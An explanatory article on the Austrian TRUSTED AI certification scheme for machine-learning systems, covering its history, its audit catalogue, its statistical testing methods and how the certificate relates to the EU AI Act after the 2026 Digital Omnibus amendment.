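# The TÜV AUSTRIA and SCCH certificate for trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act

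## The certificate, the organisations behind it and the legal terms

TRUSTED AI is an Austrian scheme for auditing and certifying systems built with machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its rules from data instead of receiving them from a programmer. TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, runs the scheme and developed it with two research partners in Upper Austria, the Software Competence Center Hagenberg (SCCH) and the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU). The certificate is a written statement by TÜV AUSTRIA that one AI system, for one defined use, meets the requirements in its audit catalogue. The scheme is voluntary, and the certificate does not replace any step that a company must take under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

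According to the scheme's web page, TÜV AUSTRIA's *Solution*, a TRUSTED AI certificate confirms the robustness, safety and suitability of an application "for defined uses and fields of application". Suppose a lift manufacturer trains camera software to hold the doors open when a person or object is in the way. The certificate would cover that software in the kind of lift the manufacturer described to the auditors. It would not cover the manufacturer as a company, its other software, or the same software used on tram doors. TÜV AUSTRIA carries out a monitoring audit every year, and the system has to be certified again after three years.

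### From a research project to a product

In 2023, TÜV AUSTRIA's chief executive, Stefan Haas, said the company was 151 years old and compared its early work on steam technology with its present work on AI, according to Land Oberösterreich's *Österreichs erstes KI-Zertifizierungszentrum startet in OÖ* (2023), a press document of the Upper Austrian government. SCCH is a research centre for data science, software and AI that links university research with Austrian firms. The institute in Linz is Sepp Hochreiter's. He co-invented the long short-term memory network, a design that let neural networks learn from long sequences such as speech or text.

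The collaboration began in 2019 between TÜV AUSTRIA and the Linz institute alone. Its first public result was the white paper *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* of March 2021, in which Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) proposed a certification procedure and an audit catalogue. They argued for certification on the grounds that drag-and-drop tools had made it easy to build a machine-learning system without knowing the method behind it. A developer might, for instance, report how well a model performs on its training data, when its performance on unseen data is what matters. Such mistakes are easy to make and hard to find afterwards. The group therefore considered some distrust of new systems reasonable, but argued that it should be directed at the developers' competence more than at the technique itself.

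The first catalogue applied only to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that come with the right answer (thousands of pictures of lift doors, each labelled "clear" or "blocked"), and only to uses with a low potential for harm. Winter and colleagues chose supervised learning because industry already used it widely and because its problems have a precise mathematical form, so an auditor can check a solution against clear rules. They introduced four levels of criticality to sort applications by the harm they could do to people, the environment or organisations. They thought robots moving freely in workspaces shared with humans were still some time away from certification. Marco Huber of the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation, who reviewed the paper, welcomed the catalogue as the first of its form and noted the same limits. The other reviewer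 was Bernhard Moser, research director of SCCH, which was not yet a partner.

SCCH joined in 2022. In March of that year, the university also began a project with both companies, which ran until February 2025. According to JKU's *Zertifizierung von Machine Learning Systemen*, the project aimed to extend the catalogue to safety-critical applications, which the 2021 paper had left out.

In the meantime the partners had founded a company, TRUSTIFAI, which opened on 27 July 2023 with its main site in Hagenberg. Upper Austria's governor, Thomas Stelzer, and its minister for economy and research, Markus Achleitner, presented it to the press with the heads of TÜV AUSTRIA and SCCH. The province aimed to become a model region for "human-centred" AI by 2030, and certification suited that goal. Stelzer promised that people could trust a certified system to work according to the state of the science,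 be reliable and meet ethical standards. Markus Manz, who ran SCCH, gave a more sober account at the same event, and his is the better guide for buyers. He described certification as primarily a technical estimate, based on tests and analyses, of what an application can do. He said the auditors then compare that estimate with the risks of the application's use and with ethical requirements.

The second white paper, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), appeared in September 2025 with contributors from all four organisations. It set out a much-revised catalogue with three parts (software security, the functioning of the model, and ethics with data privacy) and directly addressed safety-critical applications. According to TÜV AUSTRIA's web page on the scheme, which is undated but already presents the 2025 white paper, certification is limited to supervised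 learning, and other kinds of model will follow. On 3 December 2026, in the pressetext release *Geprüfte KI-Sicherheit statt Black Box*, TRUSTIFAI announced that the scheme covers both classical machine learning and applications built on generative models, which produce content such as text or images. The release gave the number of test categories as 56, and the categories on the web page, with its narrower scope, also add up to 56. The headings have apparently stayed the same while the scope grew, so a company that wants a chatbot certified would do well to ask which tests under those headings auditors now apply to generative models.

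### Who owns it, and who holds a certificate

Accounts of TRUSTIFAI's ownership differ. The 2023 Land Oberösterreich document names two shareholders, TÜV AUSTRIA and SCCH, and mentions the university only as closely linked to SCCH through SCCH's own ownership. In *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a release distributed by the Austrian press service APA-OTS, TRUSTIFAI called itself a joint venture of TÜV AUSTRIA, SCCH and the university. The university may have bought a share in between, or TRUSTIFAI may be counting the indirect link as a partnership. The 2023 account is more specific. The difference matters little for the scheme's content, since the Linz institute has worked on the catalogue from the start.

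To prepare for certification, TRUSTIFAI offers clients a first appraisal, an analysis of the gaps between their system and the catalogue, trial audits and training. TÜV AUSTRIA then issues the certificate. "Independent" certification here means that TÜV AUSTRIA is independent of the client, though it is also a shareholder in TRUSTIFAI, the firm that prepares the client.

TÜV AUSTRIA advertises TRUSTED AI as the world's first certification scheme for machine learning. In the 2025 white paper, the company's own experts used the milder phrase "one of the world's first audit catalogs", which is safer to repeat. Haas claimed in 2023 that the scheme was the only one so far to certify the quality of the finished product as well as the development process. That claim is more informative about the scheme's purpose, but it also comes from the seller.

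There is no public record of which systems have passed, or how many. Haas mentioned a series of pilot projects in 2023, Schweighofer and colleagues mentioned "several audits" of systems in production, and TRUSTIFAI mentioned numerous projects in September 2026, but none gave names. An audit does not always lead to a certificate, because a system can fail. TÜV AUSTRIA offers an online tool for checking a certificate, but it only helps people who already have the certificate's details. Anyone deciding whether to trust the scheme has no published case to study and would have to ask the company for references.

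### Six terms from European product law

Much of the vocabulary around the certificate comes from the law on ordinary products, where it has been used for decades. The lift is again a useful example for explaining it.

*Certification* is the broadest of the terms. In the definition Winter and colleagues use, an independent third party confirms that a product, person or process meets certain requirements. These may come from a law, a technical standard or, as with TRUSTED AI, the certifier itself. For example, an inspector who tests a lift's brakes against a published list and signs a statement of the result has certified the lift against that list. The statement's value depends on how good the list and the inspector are. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that trust in the auditors' competence and experienced judgement is crucial in most certification.

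*Accreditation* is a national accreditation body's formal recognition, after an examination, that a certifier is competent for a particular scheme. In the case of lifts, the lift receives a certificate and the company that inspects it receives accreditation. Sales material sometimes confuses certification with accreditation, and a certifier accredited for one kind of work may not be accredited for another.

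*Conformity assessment* is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows, before a product goes on sale or into use, that the product meets the legal requirements. The law sets these requirements, and neither the manufacturer nor a certifier can choose different ones. For example, a company that installs a lift in a block of flats must show that the lift meets the EU's safety rules for lifts. A certificate based on other requirements, however demanding, is not enough. For many products, the manufacturer may carry out the assessment itself.

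A lift manufacturer must bring in a *notified body*, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. The notifying authority is the office that examines and designates these assessors. Each designation covers only one EU law, so a company with a century of experience in lifts can be a notified body for them and have no standing to assess AI systems under the AI Act.

EU product laws tend to state their requirements in general terms, and a *harmonised standard* supplies the engineering detail. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request. The main one for lifts is EN 81-20, which covers details such as dimensions, forces and clearances. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, an installer who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume the lift meets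 the legal requirements that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. An installer may depart from the standard but must then prove safety in some other way. For the AI Act, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the equivalent documents, most of which are unfinished.

A *high-risk AI system* is one that the AI Act subjects to its strict requirements. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product regulated by the existing laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, such as software that keeps lift doors from closing on a passenger. It can also be high-risk because it serves a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, which need not involve a physical product. Software that only predicts when the lift will next need oil would normally fall under neither annex. The criticality levels in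 the 2021 white paper are separate from the Act's classes. Winter and colleagues defined these levels themselves and published their "low-risk" catalogue in March 2021, a month before the Commission proposed the Act.

Market surveillance authorities enforce these rules once a product is in use. The AI Act required every member state to name at least one, along with a notifying authority, by 2 August 2025, according to a paper of the German Bundestag. Januschewsky noted in *KI-Strategie Österreich* (2026) that Austria had still not named its market surveillance authority in November 2026.

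### Austrian policy and a rival seal

Austria's federal government has favoured certification in general without adopting any particular scheme. The ministry for climate and technology (BMK) published the government's first AI strategy, *Strategie der Bundesregierung für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), under the name AIM AT 2030. The strategy relied mainly on the EU. In it, the government promised to help shape the uniform certification and approval of AI systems in the draft AI Act, to promote technical standards, and to support research into methods for making AI safe. It also hoped for comparable quality characteristics that could be used to certify the safety of an AI system, which is close to what the Linz researchers were attempting. But the government said it wanted a common European framework to avoid isolated national solutions.

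A sentence in the strategy's implementation plan, BMK's *Strategie der Bundesregierung für Künstliche Intelligenz Umsetzungsplan 2024* (2024), fits TRUSTED AI better. The ministries wrote that Austria needs governance structures that make it easier for companies and public bodies to comply with the law and obtain voluntary certification. Their reason was that Austrians do not trust AI very much and might reject useful technology unless that trust grows. The remedies included quality standards for trustworthy AI, innovation-friendly regulation and better public knowledge of AI.

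The Austrian government is preparing a new AI strategy. On 19 November 2026 State Secretary Alexander Pröll presented an agenda titled "Kipppunkt" (tipping point), which the Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt) has published for discussion as *KI-Agenda* (2026). The finished strategy should follow in the first half of 2027. The agenda has fifteen fields of action, from computing power to the protection of creative work, and none has certification in its title. In his speech, summarised in APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026), Pröll proposed an international AI centre in Vienna under the United Nations, where experts would examine what powerful systems can do and states would build trust in one another. He stressed that this meant no additional regulation. He also called for a national effort on "physical AI", meaning AI inside machines, factories and vehicles. If this effort succeeds, Austrian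 firms will build more systems that, like the lift-door system, can injure people when they fail, and demand for outside testing should grow.

TÜV AUSTRIA will have competition in that market. On 8 September 2026 the Know Center, an Austrian research centre for trustworthy AI and data science, presented a seal called "Trustworthy AI – by Know Center". APA-OTS's *Erstes Gütesiegel für vertrauenswürdige KI vorgestellt* (2026) announced it as the first of its kind, although the scheme in Hagenberg is older. The Know Center judges applications on seven criteria. Data protection and security, transparency and fairness, and human oversight overlap with the TRUSTED AI catalogue. Digital sovereignty, economics, sustainability and "digital humanism" go well beyond whether a system works. In the first of two phases, the Know Center examines the application, and the applicant can correct any shortcomings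 and have those criteria assessed again. In the second, the applicant submits a plan for continuing to meet the requirements and commits to monitoring its own system. Under TRUSTED AI, an auditor comes back each year instead.

Unlike TÜV AUSTRIA, the Know Center has named a holder of its seal. The first seal went to a prototype AI assistant for local government that the company IT-Kommunal developed for the Österreichischer Städtebund, the association of Austrian cities and towns. The assistant drafts and edits documents, searches municipal knowledge collections, summarises long texts and transcribes meeting recordings. About 300 municipal employees were still testing it when it received the seal.

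## How a machine-learning system is audited and tested

An audit under TRUSTED AI takes three to four months from order to certificate, according to TÜV AUSTRIA's Turkish website. Winter and colleagues described the sequence in 2021, and it has hardly changed. The applicant receives the list of requirements and compares its system with them to fix obvious gaps early. Auditors and developers then meet to agree on what the certificate will cover. The auditors read the documentation, interview the people responsible for each process, and inspect technical records such as test reports and measurements. In their report, they list every point they checked and classify each failure as substantial or non-substantial.

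The audit catalogue had about 200 requirements in 2021. TÜV AUSTRIA's slide presentation *Trusted AI* (2023) gives the number as about 300. Some requirements in the 2021 version were critical, and an applicant that failed to meet any one of them got no certificate. Applicants saw the requirements but not the auditors' notes, which contained further demands for proof. Outsiders therefore could not tell how strictly an auditor had applied a given requirement.

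Of the catalogue's three parts, or pillars, *secure software development* covers matters that concern any program, such as security testing, updates and access to the code. It sets only a baseline, and Schweighofer and colleagues send systems with serious security risks to separate certification under established standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. Under *ethics and data privacy*, the auditors first consider whether anyone should build the system at all, and then where it processes personal data and whether it can identify or track people. The *functional requirements* concern the data and the model, and they take up most of the auditors' attention. They have 13 sections, which follow the life of a system. (The company's website still gives 12, the number in the 2021 catalogue.)

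| Stage | Sections | A mistake that auditors have found |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Use case; quality and risk; application domain | A simple rule from an expert would have solved the task |
| Data | Collection; analysis; pre-processing | Images from one video sat in both the training and the test data |
| Model | Development; quantitative inspection; qualitative inspection; explainability | The test set was too small for a confident conclusion |
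| Use | Operation; failure handling; transparency and communication | Nobody logged the occasions when the backup procedure took over |

### Why the auditors need a statistical test

An inspector can check the written rules of ordinary software against their purpose, but not the rules that a model has learned from data. Training a large neural network adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and small changes at the start can lead to a very different model. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) warn that a model may handle three or four inputs correctly and fail on another that lies among them. They conclude that developers have to measure how well a model works on random cases, much as medical researchers measure a drug's effect in randomised studies.

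They use the term *functional trustworthiness* for the quality that such a measurement establishes. It has three elements: a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on a risk analysis, and a valid statistical test on independent cases from that domain. Schweighofer and colleagues built the current catalogue around these elements, and give the example of a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts.

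### Step 1: define the application domain

The parts come from "machine A", which runs at several sites in Austria. The first part of the application domain definition describes the intended use and the operating conditions, including how the photographs are taken. The second lists the technical conditions for the input, such as the permitted sizes and colours of the parts and the resolution of the camera. Another company with the same machine can use these two descriptions to decide whether the detector suits its production line. The third explains how to draw random test cases, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

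The third part is easy to neglect, and it can change the result completely. Suppose 80% of the manufactured parts are blue and 20% are red. If the tester picks parts at random from the whole production, a detector that classifies every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly scores about 80%. If the tester instead picks equal numbers of each colour, a detector that scores 80% must classify at least 60% of the red parts correctly, because a perfect result on the blue half contributes only 50 percentage points and the other 30 must come from the red half.

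Testing equal numbers of parts in each colour is not always better, since it gives a rare colour far more weight than it has in the factory. Nessler and colleagues allow a tester to sample critical cases more often, provided that a sound calculation corrects for it. If 80% of the parts in production are blue and 20% are red, and the detector scores 98% on blue and 70% on red, its accuracy in production is 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 70, or 92.4%. A customer who paints mostly red parts will care more about the 70% score on red.

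Auditors often find that developers have defined the domain too broadly. In one typical case, developers intended a system for all of Europe but trained and tested it only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Other developers used image filters to simulate certain operating conditions, so the model was never trained or tested on data from the real conditions.

Two careful people may read the written definition differently. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a solution from product liability law, which is to interpret the text as an average informed user would understand it. They interpret "representative" test data, which the AI Act requires but does not define exactly, in the same way. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) supports the requirement for representative data. It argues that test cases must match the domain's statistical proportions as well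 as cover the domain, or a developer and a tester may disagree even though both did good work. Its method uses a statistical model of the domain to determine when testing may stop. A factory that counts its red and blue parts could probably build such a model, but in messier settings, a written definition interpreted by an informed reader may be the best available option.

### Step 2: set the minimum performance

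A minimum performance requirement is a threshold that the system must demonstrably reach. The developers start from the business case and the law, work out what each kind of error could cause, and set the thresholds accordingly. Nessler and colleagues stress that this differs from classical engineering, where engineers analyzing risk take the likelihood of a failure as given. In machine learning, the developers set a target for that likelihood and have to train a model that meets it.

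If the scratch detector misses a scratch, the customer may end up with a rusty part, while a false alarm wastes a good part. The manufacturer might therefore require the detector to find at least 98% of the scratched parts and to reject at most 5% of the good ones. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish between the two kinds of error. Winter and colleagues give the example of an illness that affects 100 people out of 10,000. A model that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate but finds none of the people who are ill. Auditors still meet developers who report accuracy without *recall* (the share of real defects that the system finds) or *precision* (the share of its alarms that are correct).

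Some requirements, such as an operator's ability to intervene in time, have no natural threshold, so the auditors have to judge for themselves whether a system meets them.

### Step 3: test the finished model

Suppose that the detector must classify more than 90% of parts correctly, and that it gets 94 out of 100 test parts right. That doesn't establish that it meets the requirement, because another hundred parts might have given 89. A statistical test measures how likely a detector that doesn't meet the requirement would be to score this well by chance.

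The test assumes, unless the results are strong enough to reject it, that the system's true accuracy over the whole application domain is 90% or less. This is the *null hypothesis*, and the alternative is that the true accuracy is above 90%. (Schweighofer and colleagues write both hypotheses about the observed accuracy, which must be a slip, since the observed accuracy is known without a test.) The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the true accuracy were exactly 90%. For 94 correct answers out of 100 it is 0.117. This is above the usual limit, or *significance level*, of 0.05, so the detector does not pass. With 188 correct answers out of 200, also 94%, the p-value is 0.032 and the detector passes.

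A small test set is therefore a risk for the applicant too, because a good system can fail the test. With 100 cases, the detector needs at least 96 correct answers, and one with a true accuracy of 94% will reach that only about 28% of the time. With 200 cases, it needs at least 188, and the same detector's chance of passing rises to about 58%.

The significance level is also a choice. Schweighofer and colleagues allow a stricter one for critical requirements and base the decision on the residual risk that the developers are willing to accept, which may be more than the buyer would accept. Anyone judging a certificate needs the thresholds, the number of test cases and the significance level to understand what a pass means.

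### Several requirements at once

Most systems must meet more than one requirement, and each additional test raises the chance of at least one false pass. If a system just misses all ten of its requirements, and each is tested independently at the 5% level, each test has a 95% chance of correctly withholding a pass. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one false pass.

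The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the ten tests then runs at 0.5%, and the chance of any false pass falls to just under 5%. Passing with the same accuracy now requires a larger test set. The detector's 188 out of 200 would no longer be enough, but the same 94% on 400 cases would.

How much the Bonferroni correction matters depends on how people use the results. If the certificate requires a pass on all ten tests, a system that misses even one requirement will pass them all at most 5% of the time, even without the correction. A false pass is more likely when somebody relies on each result separately, or when a developer tests ten versions of a model and keeps the one that passes. Schweighofer and colleagues take the cautious approach of applying the 5% limit to the whole set of requirements, but they acknowledge that Bonferroni becomes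 too strict when there are many tests.

### Why the test cases must be new

None of these calculations is valid if the test cases influenced the model's training. Nessler and colleagues require that no information about the test cases reaches the training process, whether through related data or through the engineers' own knowledge. Such *data leakage* makes the score too high.

Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The researchers split 112,120 images of 30,805 patients at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation. Many patients had images in both groups, and the model used features of individual patients that it had memorised. When the researchers later kept each patient's images in the same group, the model's performance fell. The scratch detector would have the same problem if two photographs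 of one part were in different groups.

Leakage can also come from data collection. If recordings of two bird species come in different audio formats, a model can learn to tell the formats apart and ignore the birds. In audits, a common error is to adjust the whole dataset, for example by rescaling it with an overall average, before separating the test data. One check is to train a model on each input feature alone. If a single feature gives almost perfect results, something has probably leaked.

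Nessler and two colleagues argue that the tester should draw new cases from the application domain after training has ended. They call it a fallacy to rely on one fixed test set, such as an approved set of scratch photographs for TÜV AUSTRIA to use on every detector. Fixed public test sets work well for comparing methods in research, but a certificate has commercial value, and developers who know the test set can tune a model to it, perhaps without meaning to. Keeping the set secret would help only for a while, since developers learn a little about it from every result. Drawing new cases is expensive, but the researchers consider the expense unavoidable for many applications. The 2021 catalogue already had a version of this rule, which required developers to run a field test on entirely new data where a failure could cause even limited harm to people.

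### Robustness, fairness and explanations

The main test covers normal conditions. *Robustness* is the ability to maintain a certain level of performance when conditions depart from the application domain. The applicant must define abnormal situations in advance, such as a green part or a dirty lens, and collect test cases for each. The auditors check how reliably the system recognises these inputs and what it does next, for instance whether it hands the part to a human inspector. They look for a similar fallback when the system's uncertainty estimate is high. Deliberate manipulation needs separate tests with known attack methods, because random sampling will hardly ever produce an attacker's input.

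Fairness matters a great deal in a system that handles job applications, but little in one that handles metal parts. The certificate applicant chooses a fairness measure and a limit before the test, as with any other performance requirement. *Statistical parity* requires every group to receive positive decisions at the same rate. *Equal opportunity* requires equal rates only among the people who actually qualify. A system generally cannot satisfy both, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness it needs, a choice that cannot be made statistically.

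In a healthcare audit, TÜV AUSTRIA found a training set that contained only light skin tones, which was good reason to suspect the model was unfair. But Nessler and colleagues would not accept a balanced training set as proof of fairness, because they think only a test of the finished model can show how it treats each group.

*Explainability* methods, which estimate which features of an input led to a decision, have a modest role in the catalogue. They can show that a model relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark in the photographs. Schweighofer and colleagues know of no method that can confirm that a model relies on the right features. Even so, auditors have met developers who trusted a model too much because an explainability method highlighted the middle of the object.

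### Step 4: watch the system in use

After certification, the factory may change its paint, lamps or mix of products. Such a *distribution shift* can lower the system's accuracy without anyone noticing. Continuing to measure accuracy would be the best safeguard, but someone has to determine the right answer for each new case, and many companies buy an AI system precisely to avoid that work. The practical substitute is to monitor the inputs.

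A mathematical result justifies this. The average error can change by at most *d*, the *total variation distance* between the old and the new inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to the same set of inputs. If the share of red parts rises from 20% to 40% and nothing else changes, *d* is 0.2, so the error can rise by at most 20 percentage points. A detector that is right on every blue part and wrong on every red one reaches this limit, since its error rises from 20% to 40%. If a detector is wrong on 2% of blue parts and 10% of red ones, its error rises only from 3.6% to 5.2%.

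The result assumes that the rule connecting inputs to correct answers stays the same. If a customer starts to count hairline marks as scratches, the photographs do not change and *d* is zero, but the detector is now wrong about many parts. Detecting this kind of change requires newly labelled cases, because monitoring the inputs cannot reveal it.

For photographs, *d* is hard to estimate. Schweighofer and colleagues propose using a neural network to condense each image into a smaller set of features, then comparing old and new features with statistical tests, again with the Bonferroni correction. Many shifts are harmless, so after an alarm the operator should label a sample of recent cases and check whether the detector still meets its requirements.

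### What happens when the model is retrained

If it does not, the obvious remedy is to train the model again with newer data. The test result, however, applies only to the exact model that the auditors tested. A network that learns to handle red parts better may get worse at blue ones, an effect that researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Under the 2021 rules any update, however small, required a new audit, though usually a shorter one. (For systems that go on changing by themselves in use, the method offers no solution.)

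Repeating the test after every update brings back the problem of multiple tests, because a company that retrains often enough will eventually pass by luck. Bonferroni is awkward here because the updates arrive one at a time. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest two alternatives. In *fixed-sequence testing*, the company tests each update at the full 5% level, but the sequence ends at the first failure. In the *fallback procedure*, the company divides the 5% among the planned updates beforehand, and the level used for one update carries over to the next only if that update passes.

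Suppose that a company plans three updates and assigns them 2.5%, 1.25% and 1.25%. The p-values are invented for illustration.

| Update | p-value | Fixed-sequence limit | Outcome | Fallback limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.050 | Pass | 0.025 | Pass |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.050 | Fail | 0.0375 | Fail |
| 3 | 0.010 | None | Not tested | 0.0125 | Pass |

Under the fallback procedure, the second update has a limit of 0.0375 because the first one passed and its 0.025 carried over. If the second had also passed, the third would have had the full 0.05. Both procedures keep the chance of approving any inadequate update at 5% or less. Fixed-sequence testing is easier for the first update to pass. A p-value of 0.04 would pass under it but fail under the fallback procedure. However, under fixed-sequence testing, one failed update blocks every later one, however good.

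Schweighofer and colleagues present both procedures as research in progress. Before its first certification, a company that expects to retrain its model should therefore agree with the auditors on how many updates it plans, which procedure will apply and where the new test cases will come from.

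## What the certificate counts for under the EU AI Act

A TRUSTED AI certificate has no legal effect of its own under the AI Act, as Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 white paper. Their scheme is not accredited, and its audit does not count as the notified-body assessment that the Act requires for some systems. They expect their approach to satisfy the European standards for high-risk AI once those are finished. Even if it does, the certificate will at most supply evidence for the Act's own procedure.

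### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. The strict requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products in Annex I, such as lifts. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed it because the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

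Accounts of the amendment give different dates for its adoption because the process had several steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council approved the amendment on 29 June. The text is dated 8 July, the day it was signed. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later.

A system already on the market when the Act's requirements for it take effect is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and selling one unit beforehand is enough to qualify. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A company that lawfully sells the first copy of a recruitment tool to a private employer in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to such employers for years without a conformity assessment. A voluntary certificate might be the only outside check those buyers see.

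### Which procedure applies to which product

Article 43 contains the conformity assessment procedures. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a convenient copy of the Act with the July changes marked.

The scratch detector from the paint factory needs no conformity assessment. Under the amended Article 6, AI used only for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A detector that looks for cracks in brake discs could therefore still be high-risk. For the scratch detector, the certificate serves only a commercial purpose, which is to show customers how well the detector works.

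A tool that screens CVs falls under Annex III, and its provider assesses it alone, in a procedure the Act calls internal control. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. It checks its own system and documents, signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. By drawing up the declaration, the provider accepts responsibility for compliance, and a certificate transfers none of it to TÜV AUSTRIA. The audit is probably most useful to the employer who buys the tool, since the Act does not require anyone outside the provider to test it before sale. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to such tools later.

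*Remote biometric identification*, such as software that picks out individuals in a station from camera images, can require a notified body. A provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or has applied common specifications, which the Commission can issue when standards are not delivered. Every other provider must use a notified body. The standards for accuracy, data and the other technical requirements are still unfinished, so a provider preparing today should plan for a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. A TRUSTED AI audit could reveal weaknesses before the official assessment, but the provider would then pay for both.

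The rules that changed most in July are those for an *AI safety component in a machine*, such as a camera that stops a press when a hand comes too close. The amendment moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where very little of the AI Act applies directly. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, and the manufacturer will follow that regulation's own assessment procedure. Guides written before July are out of date on this point. The new requirements have to reflect those of the AI Act, so evidence from an audit should remain useful, but nobody can check the catalogue against their text until the Commission has adopted them.

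Lifts stay in Section A. The maker of the lift-door software follows the procedure in the law on lifts, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. The Commission may still reduce those requirements, as it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where they are unnecessary because a product law already gives equal protection.

### How the catalogue matches the Act's requirements

Auditors have met companies that had never considered how the Act classified their system and so overlooked rules that applied to it. Articles 9 to 15 contain the main technical requirements for high-risk systems, and most of these requirements have a counterpart in the catalogue.

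| Article | Main requirement | Closest part of the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Quality and risk |
| 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data; checks for bias | Application domain; data collection, analysis and pre-processing |
| 11 | A complete technical file before sale | Transparency and communication |
| 12 | Automatic logs | Operation; failure handling |
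| 13 | Instructions that state accuracy and known limits | Transparency and communication; explainability |
| 14 | People can understand, override and stop the system | No section of its own; failure handling is closest |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Quantitative and qualitative inspection; secure software development |

The scheme matches the Act's requirements most closely on accuracy, where its statistical test goes further than the Act's wording, and least closely on human oversight. Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical file must contain, so a provider cannot submit the audit report in its place.

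Under Article 42, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them, if the scheme's reference is in the Official Journal. The July amendment added a similar rule for systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products. No such rule exists for a private certificate of accuracy or robustness.

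Another paragraph of Article 42 may help TRUSTED AI's clients more. If a provider has trained and tested a system on data that reflect the setting of its intended use, the system is presumed to comply with Article 10(4), which requires data to suit that setting. The provider needs proof that the data reflect the setting, but does not need a certificate. An audited definition of the application domain, with test cases drawn from that domain, would be good proof. This is the closest the scheme comes to having legal effect, and the presumption covers only Article 10(4).

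The Act requires reassessment after fewer updates than the scheme does. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment only after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical file do not count as substantial modifications. A provider that plans and documents the retraining of its CV tool in this way can avoid repeating the legal assessment, while the scheme's 2021 rules would require a new audit every time. If the provider also starts selling the tool for deciding promotions, it will need both a new conformity assessment and a new audit.

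### The European standards so far

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards, which JTC 21 has been writing since. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first to be ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026, three days before the rules for Annex III would have begun under the original timetable.

The Official Journal now lists the CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The Commission announced this on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

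The standard covers less than the announcements might suggest. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explained while the standard was still a draft that it was meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which obliges providers to run a quality management system. A company that follows EN 18286 has therefore organised its work in an approved way, but it gains no presumption that its CV tool is accurate enough, because that depends on the standards for Articles 9 to 15. Schweighofer and colleagues expect their approach to meet the coming standards, but this is mostly a forecast about unfinished documents. If the forecast proves correct, the presumption will apply to providers that follow the standards, whether or not they hold a certificate.

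Outsiders have trouble following how these standards are developed. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The role of the people behind TRUSTED AI is also unclear. Schweighofer and colleagues write that they follow developments closely and aim to contribute their experience from audits, but this does not establish that anyone from SCCH or TRUSTIFAI sits on JTC 21. A client who hears that the scheme's experts help to write the standards can ask which working group they belong to.

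### Good documents or good results?

Nessler and colleagues, including three of the scheme's founders, criticized the draft Act in 2023 for requiring a "huge volume of documentation" but setting no testable quality level. They compared an AI system to a knife whose maker had trained it on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. The knife is meant to cut vegetables, but it squashes bent cucumbers and mostly fails outside the kitchen. The cook needs to know how often it will fail in an ordinary household, and a description of its purpose does not provide that information. They feared that an assessment that did not measure the failure rate would create false trust, and they saw the same fault in the standards that CEN and CENELEC were drafting.

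They also thought the rules on data were misdirected. They argued that a developer may assemble training data in any way that produces a good model, including by adding extra examples of rare cases. For test data, they considered the phrase "sufficiently representative" meaningless without the random sampling that their own method requires.

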